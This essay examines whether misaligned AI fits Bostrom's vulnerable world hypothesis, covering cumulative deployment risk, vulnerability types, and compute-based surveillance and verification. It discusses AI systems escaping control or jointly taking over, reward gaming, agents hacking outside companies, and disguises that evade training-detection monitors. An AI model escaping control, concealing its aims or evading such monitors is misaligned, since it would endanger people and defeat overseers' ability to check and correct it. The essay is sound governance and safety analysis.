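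Developers can also create a new risk without training a new model. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating and regulating AI risk, treats risk as changing with a system's data, computing power and conditions of use. A model that is harmless when it answers letters may be dangerous once it can move a bank's money. *The Loss of Control Playbook* argues that "every deployment is a roll of the dice" because each change in a system's abilities, setting or permissions reopens the question of whether it will cause a loss of control.

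Even an update to a working system can be the fatal draw. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) gives the example of the Viking 1 lander, which engineers had built to accept updates so that they could correct mistakes. In November 1982, after the lander had worked on Mars for six years, they sent it new battery software. The update overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact.

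What counts as one draw matters because the vulnerable world hypothesis has no time limit. If each deployment is a draw, almost any lasting risk will eventually cause a catastrophe. A risk of one in a thousand per year adds up to 95 per cent over 3,000 years. On that reading, today's nuclear weapons might well be a black ball, yet Bostrom calls them grey. The hypothesis therefore needs a period over which to add up the risk. Bostrom hints at one in his example of a moderately easy way to make a pathogen that kills billions, where he expects civilization to last only a few years. For AI, a natural period is the time until the vulnerability closes.

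### Small risks that add up

Suppose each of *n* deployments has the same independent probability *p* of devastating civilization. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The same formula applies when several developers judge one decision, but here a single developer could take all *n* risks. If each deployment carries a 1 per cent risk of devastation, the chance of devastation is 39 per cent over 50 deployments and 95 per cent over 300. Only the 95 per cent figure could reasonably count as "extremely likely".

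A small monthly risk can add up to a large one. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the existential risk from each frontier company, with 1 per cent a month as an example. A company at that cap would run a risk of about 11 per cent over a year. The group estimates that AI could go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in about 18 months at full speed. If their risks were independent, five companies at the cap would together run a risk of 60 per cent over those 18 months and 95 per cent over five years. Careful companies might stay well below the cap.

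Gan follows Bostrom in distinguishing state hazard from step hazard. State hazard is the risk from having a system of a given capability in use, and it accumulates every month. Step hazard is the risk from advancing to a stronger system, and it depends on how far capability rises, regardless of how long that takes. If most of the danger is step hazard, each new model is a draw from the urn, and developers can stop drawing by not training new models. If most of it is state hazard, the draws continue for as long as anyone uses the existing models.

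Real deployments also differ greatly in how dangerous they are. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim gives a formula for systems whose components have unequal failure rates and can each bring down the whole system. The chance of system failure is 1 minus the product of each component's chance of not failing. If ten AI deployments each carry a 0.1 per cent risk and one carries a 20 per cent risk, the total risk is about 21 per cent, nearly all of it from the one. The number of deployments is therefore a poor measure of total risk if a few of them carry most of the danger.

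### Many tries and a single shot

Most deployments so far may not belong in the count, because the systems were too weak to devastate civilization whatever their goals. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith places the "first critical try" at the point where AI could first take over the world if it chose to. Until then, people are safe because AI is incapable of taking over, but afterwards their safety depends on its motives. He adds that people may not know when this point arrives, and that more critical tries may follow as developers build stronger systems.

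Yudkowsky argues that a long series of attempts can still amount to a single chance. Before the Second World War, France built the Maginot Line, reformed its army and planned for several kinds of German invasion. French soldiers could lose a skirmish and fight again, but when Germany came through the Ardennes in 1940, France fell and could not try again with better defences. Carlsmith accepts that nobody learns from an existential failure, but stresses that people can learn from lesser incidents, such as catching an AI system in a failed attempt to seize power. He adds that complicated projects, such as the moon landing, sometimes succeed the first time. Yudkowsky allows that earlier experience helps but doubts that it will help enough.

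If nearly all the danger lies in the first critical system, the original urn metaphor fits fairly well and repetition hardly matters. The hypothesis would then hold only if that one deployment were extremely likely to end in devastation. If critical deployments continue, the total risk can still be high even when each one is much safer.

Gan's scenario falls between these two. It uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe over the 18 months at full speed, and assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. On those figures, the chance of catastrophe in the first 15 months is about 29 per cent. If nothing goes wrong in that time, the chance in the remaining three months is about 65 per cent. These figures are illustrative judgements, not measurements, but they show how more than a year of safe deployments could be weak evidence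 that the next few will be safe.

### Risks with a shared cause

The repeated-risk formula assumes that deployments fail independently. Suppose instead that every developer uses the same training method, which has a 50 per cent chance of containing a dangerous flaw. If the flaw exists, each deployment carries a 2 per cent risk; otherwise, there is no risk. The average risk per deployment is still 1 per cent, but the total risk grows differently as deployments increase.

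| Number of deployments | Independent risks of 1% | Even chance that all carry 2% or none carries any |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% |
| 300 | 95% | Just under 50% |

With a shared flaw, the total risk can never pass 50 per cent, because there is a 50 per cent chance that the flaw is absent. Independent risks meet the "extremely likely" clause after a few hundred deployments, but a shared flaw never meets it, however many deployments there are.

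The 50 per cent expresses uncertainty about whether the flaw exists. If it does, 300 deployments make a catastrophe almost certain, and AI is a black ball. If it doesn't, AI is harmless in this respect. Research or experience could move the figure towards zero or 100. After 50 deployments without a catastrophe, the chance that the flaw exists falls from 50 to 27 per cent, and the risk from the next deployment falls from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. With independent risks of a known size, it would stay at 1 per cent. A run of safe deployments is reassuring only to the extent that the next system resembles the previous ones, and stronger systems may reveal flaws that weaker ones could not.

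The two cases also suggest different types of vulnerability. A flaw that developers believe isn't there fits Type-0, provided they would have gone ahead even if well coordinated. A series of known, independent risks looks more like Type-2a. Each developer weighs its own 1 per cent risk against its own profits, and no one is responsible for the 95 per cent risk from the whole series. A coordinated group would have to consider that total risk, and might stop. The series resembles Type-2b in that each deployment contributes only a little to the total, but it contributes a small chance of an enormous disaster rather than a small amount of damage.

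The risks from different AI deployments probably fall somewhere between fully independent and all sharing a single cause. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on how insurers could cover AI agents, distinguishes three ways many losses could happen together: many products may depend on one supplier, the same outside event may affect separate systems, or agents may cause trouble for one another. Developers maintain several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications on them keep a backup from another developer. This variety helps when one model breaks down, but it would help much less if every developer's training method produced the same dangerous goals.

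In the table, one failure is enough for devastation, so shared causes lower the total. When devastation requires several failures at once, shared causes make it more likely. Suppose two systems each have a 1 per cent chance of escaping control in a given month, and people could contain either one but not both. If the escapes are independent, the probability that both happen in that month is one in 10,000. If the systems always escape together, the probability is one in 100.

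Carlsmith describes how AI agents could fail together without communicating. A war might give them all an opportunity to escape, or one agent might try and others might join in when they saw it. People might deal with one escape before a second began six months later, but they might lose control of both if the escapes came days apart.

### The limits of the urn

Bostrom's amended urn, with its textured balls, tied balls and many hands, accounts for some of this. The textures correspond to tests and minor incidents, which give some warning about AI systems. The ties between balls are unusually strong in AI because a capable model helps build its successor. In Gan's scenario, research with the same computing power goes ten times as fast at the end of the 18 months as at the beginning. The many hands are rival developers, who also learn from what the leader pulls out.

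The urn metaphor suggests that a technology's danger is fixed before anyone invents it, just as a ball's colour is fixed before anyone draws it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) objects that a technology's destructive power depends on everything around it. Fire is much less dangerous in a society with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building laws. Whether a microbe can cause a pandemic depends partly on which immune defences people already have, so physics alone doesn't determine whether an easy recipe for disaster exists.

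Manheim finds the urn insufficient for another reason and proposes the image of a robot exploring a landscape, where it may find rewards, fall into a trap, or dig so much that the ground collapses. The collapse stands for a fifth kind of vulnerability, in which white and grey balls accumulate until society depends on too many fragile systems. Modern farms, for example, need satellites, specialized chips and remote servers as well as people and land. Manheim notes that proving no single invention can destroy civilization would not refute Bostrom's hypothesis as precisely stated, because it refers to "a set of capabilities".

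That wording also best accommodates misaligned AI, which is a defect in an invention rather than something anybody sets out to invent. The danger arises when developers can build systems powerful enough to devastate civilization but cannot reliably control what those systems pursue. If developers learned to control such systems before they could build them, the ability to build them might be a white ball.

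### What could close the vulnerability?

In Bostrom's terms, misaligned AI would open a vulnerability once the dangerous combination existed. Like the vulnerability in "easy nukes", it could later close, and better alignment methods are the most direct way to close it.

The risk of each deployment doesn't have to reach zero for the total risk to stay limited. Suppose the first critical deployment carries a 1 per cent risk, and each later one carries 5 per cent less risk than the one before, so that the second carries 0.95 per cent. The total never rises above about 18 per cent, however many deployments follow. If every deployment carried a 1 per cent risk, the total would approach certainty. Whether repeated deployment meets Bostrom's threshold therefore depends on whether alignment improves faster than growing capabilities add new danger.

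Nobody knows how fast AI safety can improve. In Gan's scenario, if developers put all their computing power into safety research, they halve the hazard every 2.9 months. The hazard from the most capable model must halve nearly six times to fall below a limit of about 1 per cent a month, which takes at least 17 months. The calculation assumes that what researchers learn from today's models will keep protecting people from later ones. If that knowledge becomes less useful as models change, each new generation could reopen the vulnerability.

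*The Loss of Control Playbook* argues that even successful alignment might not be enough. It distinguishes misalignment from what it calls pure malfunction. For example, when older GPT models were asked about a rare string of characters, they explained the word "distribute" instead. An equally unpredictable fault in a powerful system with wide permissions might cause a loss of control. That would be a different vulnerability from misaligned AI, but the world would still be vulnerable.

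Protective AI might close the vulnerability by containing systems that misbehave, although it would need to be free of whatever flaw affected them. Stopping new entrants would at least limit the number of draws. Bostrom observes that the first developer's caution helps little if many incautious developers rush in afterwards. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower that starts six months behind initially gets about 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and catches up a year after the leader halts. The pause ends the leader's step hazard, but the follower adds a new hazard once it reaches the dangerous range of capability.

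Keeping newcomers out would not make the existing developers safer. Even if everyone stopped training new models, the vulnerability might remain. Bostrom notes that a world that had lost the ability to make nuclear weapons could still be vulnerable because of the weapons it already had. Powerful AI models would likewise remain in use, and nobody could recall a model once its developer had published the weights.

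## Which type fits which case, and where does the classification fail?

Misaligned AI can fall under different types of vulnerability, depending on who deploys it, why, and how many others could do the same. A careful developer's undetected defect is a Type-0 case, a race between two states is usually Type-2a, and an economy that gradually hands its decisions to AI is Type-2b. A small group that recklessly modifies a published model fits none of Bostrom's definitions exactly. Some critics doubt that the vulnerable world hypothesis applies to misaligned AI at all.

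### Four tests

Four questions, asked in order, sort most cases:

1. Could one actor cause devastation alone? If it takes the combined effect of a great many small actions, the case is Type-2b.
2. Does the actor want devastation? If so, and if the motive is rare but the technology is widely available, the case is Type-1.
3. Would the actor go ahead even if everyone with the technology were well coordinated? If so, because it wrongly believes that the benefits outweigh the costs, the case is Type-0.
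4. How many actors have the capability? If only a few do, and the incentives would tempt a normal person in their position, the case is Type-2a.

The table applies these tests to four cases. Each case assumes an AI powerful enough to devastate civilization, by itself in the first three and together with many other systems in the fourth.

| Case | Could one actor do it alone? | Does the actor want it? | Would it go ahead if all were coordinated? | How many could do it? | Type |
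|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer, undetected defect | Yes | No | Yes, by mistake | One or a few | Type-0 |
| Two states racing | Yes | No | No | Two | Type-2a |
| Small group modifying an open model | Yes | No | No, if the others could stop it | Thousands | None exactly |
| Economy that delegates its decisions | No | No | No | Millions | Type-2b |

These tests identify the cause of a catastrophe, but not how likely it is. A race with a 20 per cent risk of disaster could fit the wording of Type-2a without making the vulnerable world hypothesis true.

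### The four cases

Suppose a developer tests a system for a year, finds nothing wrong, and deploys it with a defect that causes a disaster. If it would have done the same without rivals, the case is Type-0. But suppose that without rivals it would have tested for a second year, with a 30 per cent chance of finding the defect. Then there is a 30 per cent chance that rivalry made the difference and a 70 per cent chance that the disaster would have happened anyway. Bostrom's test depends on whether coordinated actors would proceed, not on when, so it doesn't clearly classify this case.

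The race between states has a similar complication. Bostrom remarks that "safe first strike" would be much less alarming if the two powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. This suggests testing an AI case by asking whether two states on such good terms would still have launched the system. If they would have waited, rivalry caused the disaster, and the case is Type-2a. If they would have launched it because both thought it was safe, the case is Type-0, even if the real states were racing. A treaty would help in the Type-2a case but might do nothing in the Type-0 case.

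The small-group case is harder to classify. Modifying a published model can be very cheap. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars making an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic pathogen. That experiment concerned misuse, but a start-up could also retrain a model to stop asking for permission because the requests slowed its work. If the modified model then caused a catastrophe, the case would not be Type-1, because nobody wanted the catastrophe, or Type-2b, because one group caused it alone. Nor would it fit Type-2a, which covers a few powerful actors with a common motive, because thousands of groups could modify a model this way and only the most careless would.

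Bostrom's reasoning about Type-1 fits this case better than his definition does. He argues that for any action, however "imprudent, immoral, or self-defeating", some fraction of people would choose to take it. This argument holds even if those people are only imprudent. If 10,000 groups could modify the model and one in 1,000 were reckless enough to do it dangerously, about ten groups would be that reckless. The reckless residual is therefore a useful addition to Bostrom's scheme.

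The number of actors who have a capability can also be unclear. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for much of the Cold War the United States delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons several levels down the chain of command. Similarly, there may be only five frontier developers, but each may have many employees who could start a deployment or copy a model.

The delegating economy is Type-2b as long as no single system could cause the devastation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts. One of them worried about many AI systems pursuing conflicting goals that nobody intended, and thought isolated technical fixes could not correct this because it comes from feedback between AI agents and human institutions. Bostrom's Type-2b example "runaway mob" resembles this case more closely than "worse global warming" does. The mob keeps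 growing because it kills anyone it meets who refuses to join. A company that refuses to delegate risks bankruptcy rather than death, but in both cases refusing becomes more dangerous as more others join.

Delegation can also make it possible for one system to cause a catastrophe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* compares giving powerful AI broad access and permissions across society to sitting on a powder keg, which misalignment or malfunction could set off. Millions of customers might have granted that access, while a single developer supplied the system that was misaligned or malfunctioned. The answer to the first test would then change from no to yes as delegation spread, and the type would depend on why that developer deployed its system.

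### How the type changes as AI gets cheaper

A technology can pass through several types as it spreads. Bostrom expects that some black balls would at first be hard to use and require special equipment, so it might be several years before an average person could master them. During that time, screening the few people with access could reduce the risk considerably and give governments a chance to prepare a more lasting solution.

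The first dangerous AI system might come from one careful developer with no close rivals, and the main worry would then be a hidden defect (Type-0). Once rivals caught up, each might deploy early for fear of the others (Type-2a). If the cost of building such a system then halved every year, it would fall from $10 billion to about $10 million in ten years, and thousands of organizations could afford one. Some would be reckless, and a few might want destruction, which would make the case Type-1. Publishing a model's weights could cause the same change almost immediately.

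Suppose one capable organization in 1,000 would recklessly deploy such a system. With five capable organizations, the chance that at least one would do so is about 0.5 per cent. With 100 it is about 10 per cent, and with 10,000 it is over 99.9 per cent. The chance rises because there are more capable organizations, even though they are no more reckless on average.

The earlier dangers might remain. Two states could still be racing to build the most powerful systems while thousands of small groups experimented with last year's models. An agreement among five developers could prevent disaster for a time and then become nearly useless. This sequence isn't inevitable, because better defences or safer training methods might arrive before dangerous systems become cheap. But a government that chooses its remedy based only on who can build dangerous AI today might soon have the wrong one.

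### Would a well-governed world make the same mistake?

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, devastation is extremely likely unless civilization sufficiently leaves the semi-anarchic default condition. But a Type-0 disaster is, by definition, one that well-coordinated actors would also cause. If a world government would have trusted the same faulty test as a company, leaving the default condition would not have helped. A hidden defect in AI might therefore seem not to be an instance of the hypothesis.

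The wording of the hypothesis doesn't support this conclusion. "The patient will die unless a surgeon operates" can be true even if the patient might also die in surgery. In the same way, the "unless" clause describes what will happen if civilization stays in the default condition, but doesn't guarantee safety if it leaves. Type-0 is also the only one of the four types whose definition doesn't mention the default condition. Bostrom says that effective policing and global governance together would stabilize "most" vulnerabilities, which leaves room for exceptions.

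The objection is more damaging to the case for Bostrom's remedies. Suppose the chance of devastation is 95 per cent in the default condition. The hypothesis gives a powerful reason for strong governance if such governance would reduce that chance to 40 per cent, but almost no reason if it would reduce it only to 94 per cent, though the hypothesis is equally true in both cases. Bostrom claims that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. That assumes governance would work against the vulnerability in question, which is doubtful for hidden defects in AI.

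A defender of governance could reply that a well-governed world would have more time to find the defect. Bostrom wants global institutions to be able to regulate development races and the deployment of possible black balls. An institution with those powers could require years of testing and stop careless developers from following a cautious one. But it might also be overconfident, and Bostrom concedes in a note that leaders with strong surveillance powers might be more or less prone to foolish decisions of this kind. Governance would help against Type-0 only if it led to better evidence, or to more patience while researchers looked for it.

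### Is the danger misalignment or power?

Nielsen calls a takeover by rogue superintelligence the "most discussed instance" of the vulnerable world hypothesis, but thinks the emphasis on it is a mistake. He thinks the deeper danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether people or machines wielded it. He worries that people who find a machine takeover implausible will dismiss the whole risk.

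In Nielsen's main example, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligent system to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. A well-aligned system might refuse. But armies, open-source developers and people who want an AI that hides no truths would set different limits, and they could reuse the techniques that made the first system safe. "Recipe for ruin" is Nielsen's term for a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. If any exist, he expects superintelligence to speed up their discovery.

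If Nielsen is right, solving alignment could change the type of vulnerability without removing it. If every AI system did exactly what its user wanted, no AI would be misaligned, but each member of the apocalyptic residual would have help comparable to that of a team of brilliant scientific advisers. The world might then face a Type-1 vulnerability instead.

Nielsen also argues that alignment work can hasten the danger. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots. The technique contributed to ChatGPT's success, which helped start an expensive race towards superintelligence.

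One reader objected that a rogue AI could kill everyone without discovering any special recipe for doing so. AI systems might run ordinary robots and much of the world's infrastructure, then act together to cut people off from basic needs. Nielsen could answer that AI itself would be the black ball, but the reader thought this would stretch the hypothesis, which usually concerns something people can deploy with few resources.

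Applying the hypothesis to an expensive and difficult technology stretches Nielsen's version, but not Bostrom's. In Bostrom's version, cheap and easy destruction is typical of Type-1, whereas "safe first strike" needs a superpower with a large nuclear arsenal. In a postscript of June 2025, Nielsen acknowledges that Bostrom's version allows for an expensive and difficult technology, and says he simplified it for a short talk. He expects the first superintelligence to be extremely expensive, but thinks that if people can build an expensive one, they will probably learn to build cheap ones too.

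Control still matters for the choice of remedy. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argued in response to Nielsen that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, its alignment should be the goal. Nielsen replied that alignment is only a means to safety, and that the market will probably supply plenty of alignment because companies want products that behave well. That prediction is plausible for faults that customers notice, but much less so for a hidden defect, which might not reduce sales until it caused a disaster.

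### How misaligned would the system have to be?

A slightly misaligned system might not endanger anyone. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an AI system could find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

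Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment severe enough to make a system prefer disempowering humanity. In catastrophic underweighting, the system gives far too little weight to the harm of doing so. In rapid swamping, it values some other goal so highly that achieving the goal outweighs that harm. Suppose a system assigns a value *g* to what it would gain by taking over and *d* to the harm, and prefers to take over if *g* is greater than *d*. If the right values are 10 for *g* and 1,000 for *d*, a system that sets *d* at 5 is a case of underweighting, and one that sets *g* at 2,000 is a case of swamping. A system that sets *d* at 900 is also misaligned, but it would still reject a takeover.

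Researchers have found many milder failures. One system, rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand much more about what people want. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds.

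That test is weak evidence about the systems of 2026, because GPT-4o is an old model and a system can give the right answer to a moral question without acting on it. Thorstad himself points out that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us. More recent agents have tried to hack outside companies during real work, so bad behaviour isn't limited to simple systems in games. But those incidents fall far short of the disregard for human life that a catastrophe would require, and they don't answer his main objection.

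Thorstad also examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model a system that can either shut itself down, which leads to one permanent state, or stay on and reach several others. If rewards are assigned to these states at random, staying on is usually better, because the highest reward is more likely to fall in the larger group. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the system can never leave. By the same reasoning, most systems should then enter Dreamland. If a clever system would see that those states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict whether it would resist shutdown. Training also doesn't assign rewards at random, so the theorem is weak evidence about the goals that real systems acquire.

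One could reply that Thorstad asks whether AI would permanently disempower humanity, while the ordinary version of the vulnerable world hypothesis requires a less extreme outcome. Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, and a system could cause that many deaths without wanting to rule the world. This makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, but a system that knowingly killed a billion people would still have to be severely misaligned.

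Severity may also depend on how a system behaves when it has a chance to go rogue. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that safety depends mainly on whether a system rejects such opportunities, and less on whether it shares people's long-term values. A system with nearly the right goals might then be unsafe, and one with very strange goals might be safe, but only if it rejected every dangerous opportunity it actually met. If it rejected 99.99 per cent of 100,000 such opportunities, it would still take about ten.

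*Senses of alignment by default* describes a more optimistic position, that misalignment is possible but ordinary commercial incentives are strong enough to stop companies from deploying dangerously misaligned systems. If that were true, the default outcome would be safety, and the vulnerable world hypothesis would be false for misaligned AI. But commercial incentives would probably do little to stop a company from deploying a system with a hidden defect.

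In his 2023 notes, Nielsen proposed a rough converse of the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable. He suggested treating the two as ends of a continuum. Someone who saw a one-in-five chance that current training methods normally produce severely misaligned systems would have good reason to reject the friendly hypothesis, but not enough to accept the vulnerable one because of AI. That person could still support drastic remedies, but would have to weigh their drawbacks against how much of the risk they would remove.

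## Would surveillance stop the deployment of misaligned AI?

Watching whole populations would add little protection against misaligned AI as long as building a dangerous system takes tens of thousands of scarce chips, because inspectors could instead watch the chips and the few companies that own them. Watching chips becomes less effective every year, however, as developers need less computing power to reach the same capability. Cameras and meters that track chip use also can't show whether a system is misaligned.

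### The High-tech Panopticon

In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" sketch, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name deliberately, as a reminder that a government might use such a system in other ways.

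Bostrom suggests that the cost of surveillance might fall to around $140 per person a year. Monitoring all eight billion people would then cost about $1.1 trillion a year or, by his estimate, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Surveillance might even save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

Bostrom's main reason for considering universal surveillance is the "easy nukes" scenario, where the police would have to stop each attack while the attacker was still preparing it. There are cruder alternatives, such as locking up everyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A milder policy would be to make only people on a watch list wear a surveillance tag.

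He also argues that waiting for a clear threat could be fatal. Building a reliable system would take many years, but somebody could publish a recipe for mass destruction tomorrow, leaving hours or days to respond. A government might therefore build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

### Where watching people helps

The Panopticon is a remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities, and Bostrom claims much less for it against other types. Most Type-2b cases don't need it because a state can punish offenders afterwards, as with carbon emissions. He makes an exception for cases like "runaway mob", where a harmful group grows too quickly for ordinary policing.

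In Type-2a cases, surveillance might make things worse. The bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. Better surveillance could make arms treaties easier to verify, but Bostrom finds it equally plausible that its overall effect would be harmful. In a race to superintelligence, a government that watched all its own engineers would still fear its rival's project.

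Surveillance has a better chance of stopping a small group that recklessly modifies a published model. Bostrom points out that officers could see everything people typed and everything on their screens, so encryption would not protect them. But the tags monitor people, so they could miss a misaligned AI system doing harm from a data centre while its developers slept. The Panopticon would also rely on AI to interpret the video from eight billion tags. If that AI were misaligned, the surveillance system might help to cause a catastrophe.

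### Why chips are easier to watch

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, made the standard case for governing AI through computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy secretly, but chips are physical objects that governments can count and stop someone from getting. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity and cooling.

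*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the supply chain for AI chips still depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips require. Three firms make the necessary high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If governments could not keep track of new chips, they could stop production by acting at a handful of sites.

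In the "easy nukes" scenario, the argument for watching everyone depends on the dangerous materials being available everywhere. That argument doesn't apply to frontier AI while a few companies control the supply.

### How monitoring would work

Most proposals for monitoring AI training use either the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model or the speed of the cluster that trains it. California's Senate Bill 53 uses the total. According to the National Law Review, the law covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million.

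Surveillance also requires reporting, and in California the companies do it. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the state's law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check it. Under an international agreement, states would also have to declare the chips they already had, chipmakers would report new ones, and inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

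Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose more detailed records of computing use for companies that have agreed to slow down. A company would log every job on its chips, with its owner, time, data and chip-hours, and convert different chips to a common unit. It would then sort the jobs by whether they could make AI more capable. In one of their examples, research on capabilities takes 64 per cent of computing power and serving customers takes 19 per cent. The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Anthropic already reports how it divides its computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it also says that it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

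Inspectors also need ways to check an operator's reports without trusting the operator. The simplest methods are long established. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests putting cameras in data centres and checking building plans for hidden rooms, which the International Atomic Energy Agency already does at nuclear sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another method, in which the inspector stores a time-stamped digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves the data centre. The operator must later show that its declared work matches the fingerprints.

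Electricity use gives a further check. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly process data and exchange results, so the power they draw rises and falls rhythmically. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method to detect this rhythm in readings taken at least twice a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that an operator had declared to be ordinary use of a finished model, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies to a single chip, using measurements from an Nvidia H200.

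Finally, hardware could do some of the checking. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes secure devices, attached to AI chips, that could confirm that a model had stayed under an agreed size or reached a required score on a safety test. They could do this without exposing the operator's secrets, which would matter a great deal in a military data centre, but they could not check data centres that lacked them.

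### What could a developer hide?

An operator could try to disguise training in a data centre that inspectors already watch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warned in April that nobody had systematically tested whether software for classifying workloads could withstand deliberate evasion. Kimpson and colleagues have since tried eight disguises against their method for detecting training, and only one worked. An operator who varied the amount of work in each training step to an extreme degree could hide training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a whole day. In small-scale experiments, the operator also needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing power to get an equally good model. These results come from simulated data centres, and a state with a real one might find a disguise that the researchers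 did not test.

Dean and Larsen worry that a company could also keep dishonest accounts, by renting outside chips and leaving them off its books or by labelling research on capabilities as something else. They think their basic scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, though extra auditing might limit the error to about 6 per cent.

Undeclared data centres are harder to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has used public sources to locate the buildings that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It targeted only large sites and could trace far more chips to an owner than to a building. Even so, between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Most of these probably belong to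 ordinary businesses, but inspectors would have to find them all at the start of an agreement.

According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a violator might also develop forbidden methods on a small secret cluster and then use them on a large registered one, since full-scale training needs far more chips. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods on the registered cluster, but that would not help if the secret cluster were large enough to train the dangerous system by itself.

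Most of these checks concern training, but the harm comes from deployment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that it is difficult to verify anything about every running copy of a model. The most promising approach it finds is to keep the model's weights in a few monitored places and protect them even from the developer's own staff. This approach cannot work for a model whose weights are already public.

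### How fast does a threshold lose its meaning?

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 4, 2026) gives data on how Anthropic's models had improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Many frontier models therefore fall below the threshold that California uses to define them. Anthropic is still covered if it has trained even one larger model, but a newcomer that matched its smaller models would not be.

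Better methods explain much of this. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If some capability takes 10^26 operations today, then after *t* years it will take

10^26 / 6^*t*

operations. The requirement halves about every four and a half months and falls tenfold in just over 15 months. The table converts this into chips, assuming that an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and that training lasts 100 days.

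| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 22 |

On these assumptions, after about seven months the required cluster would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. A patient violator could already stay below that size, because 10,000 chips would finish the same training run in a little over nine months. Each year, a given number of unregistered chips could also support more of these runs. If 100,000 were missing, they could support three runs at once today and about 120 in two years.

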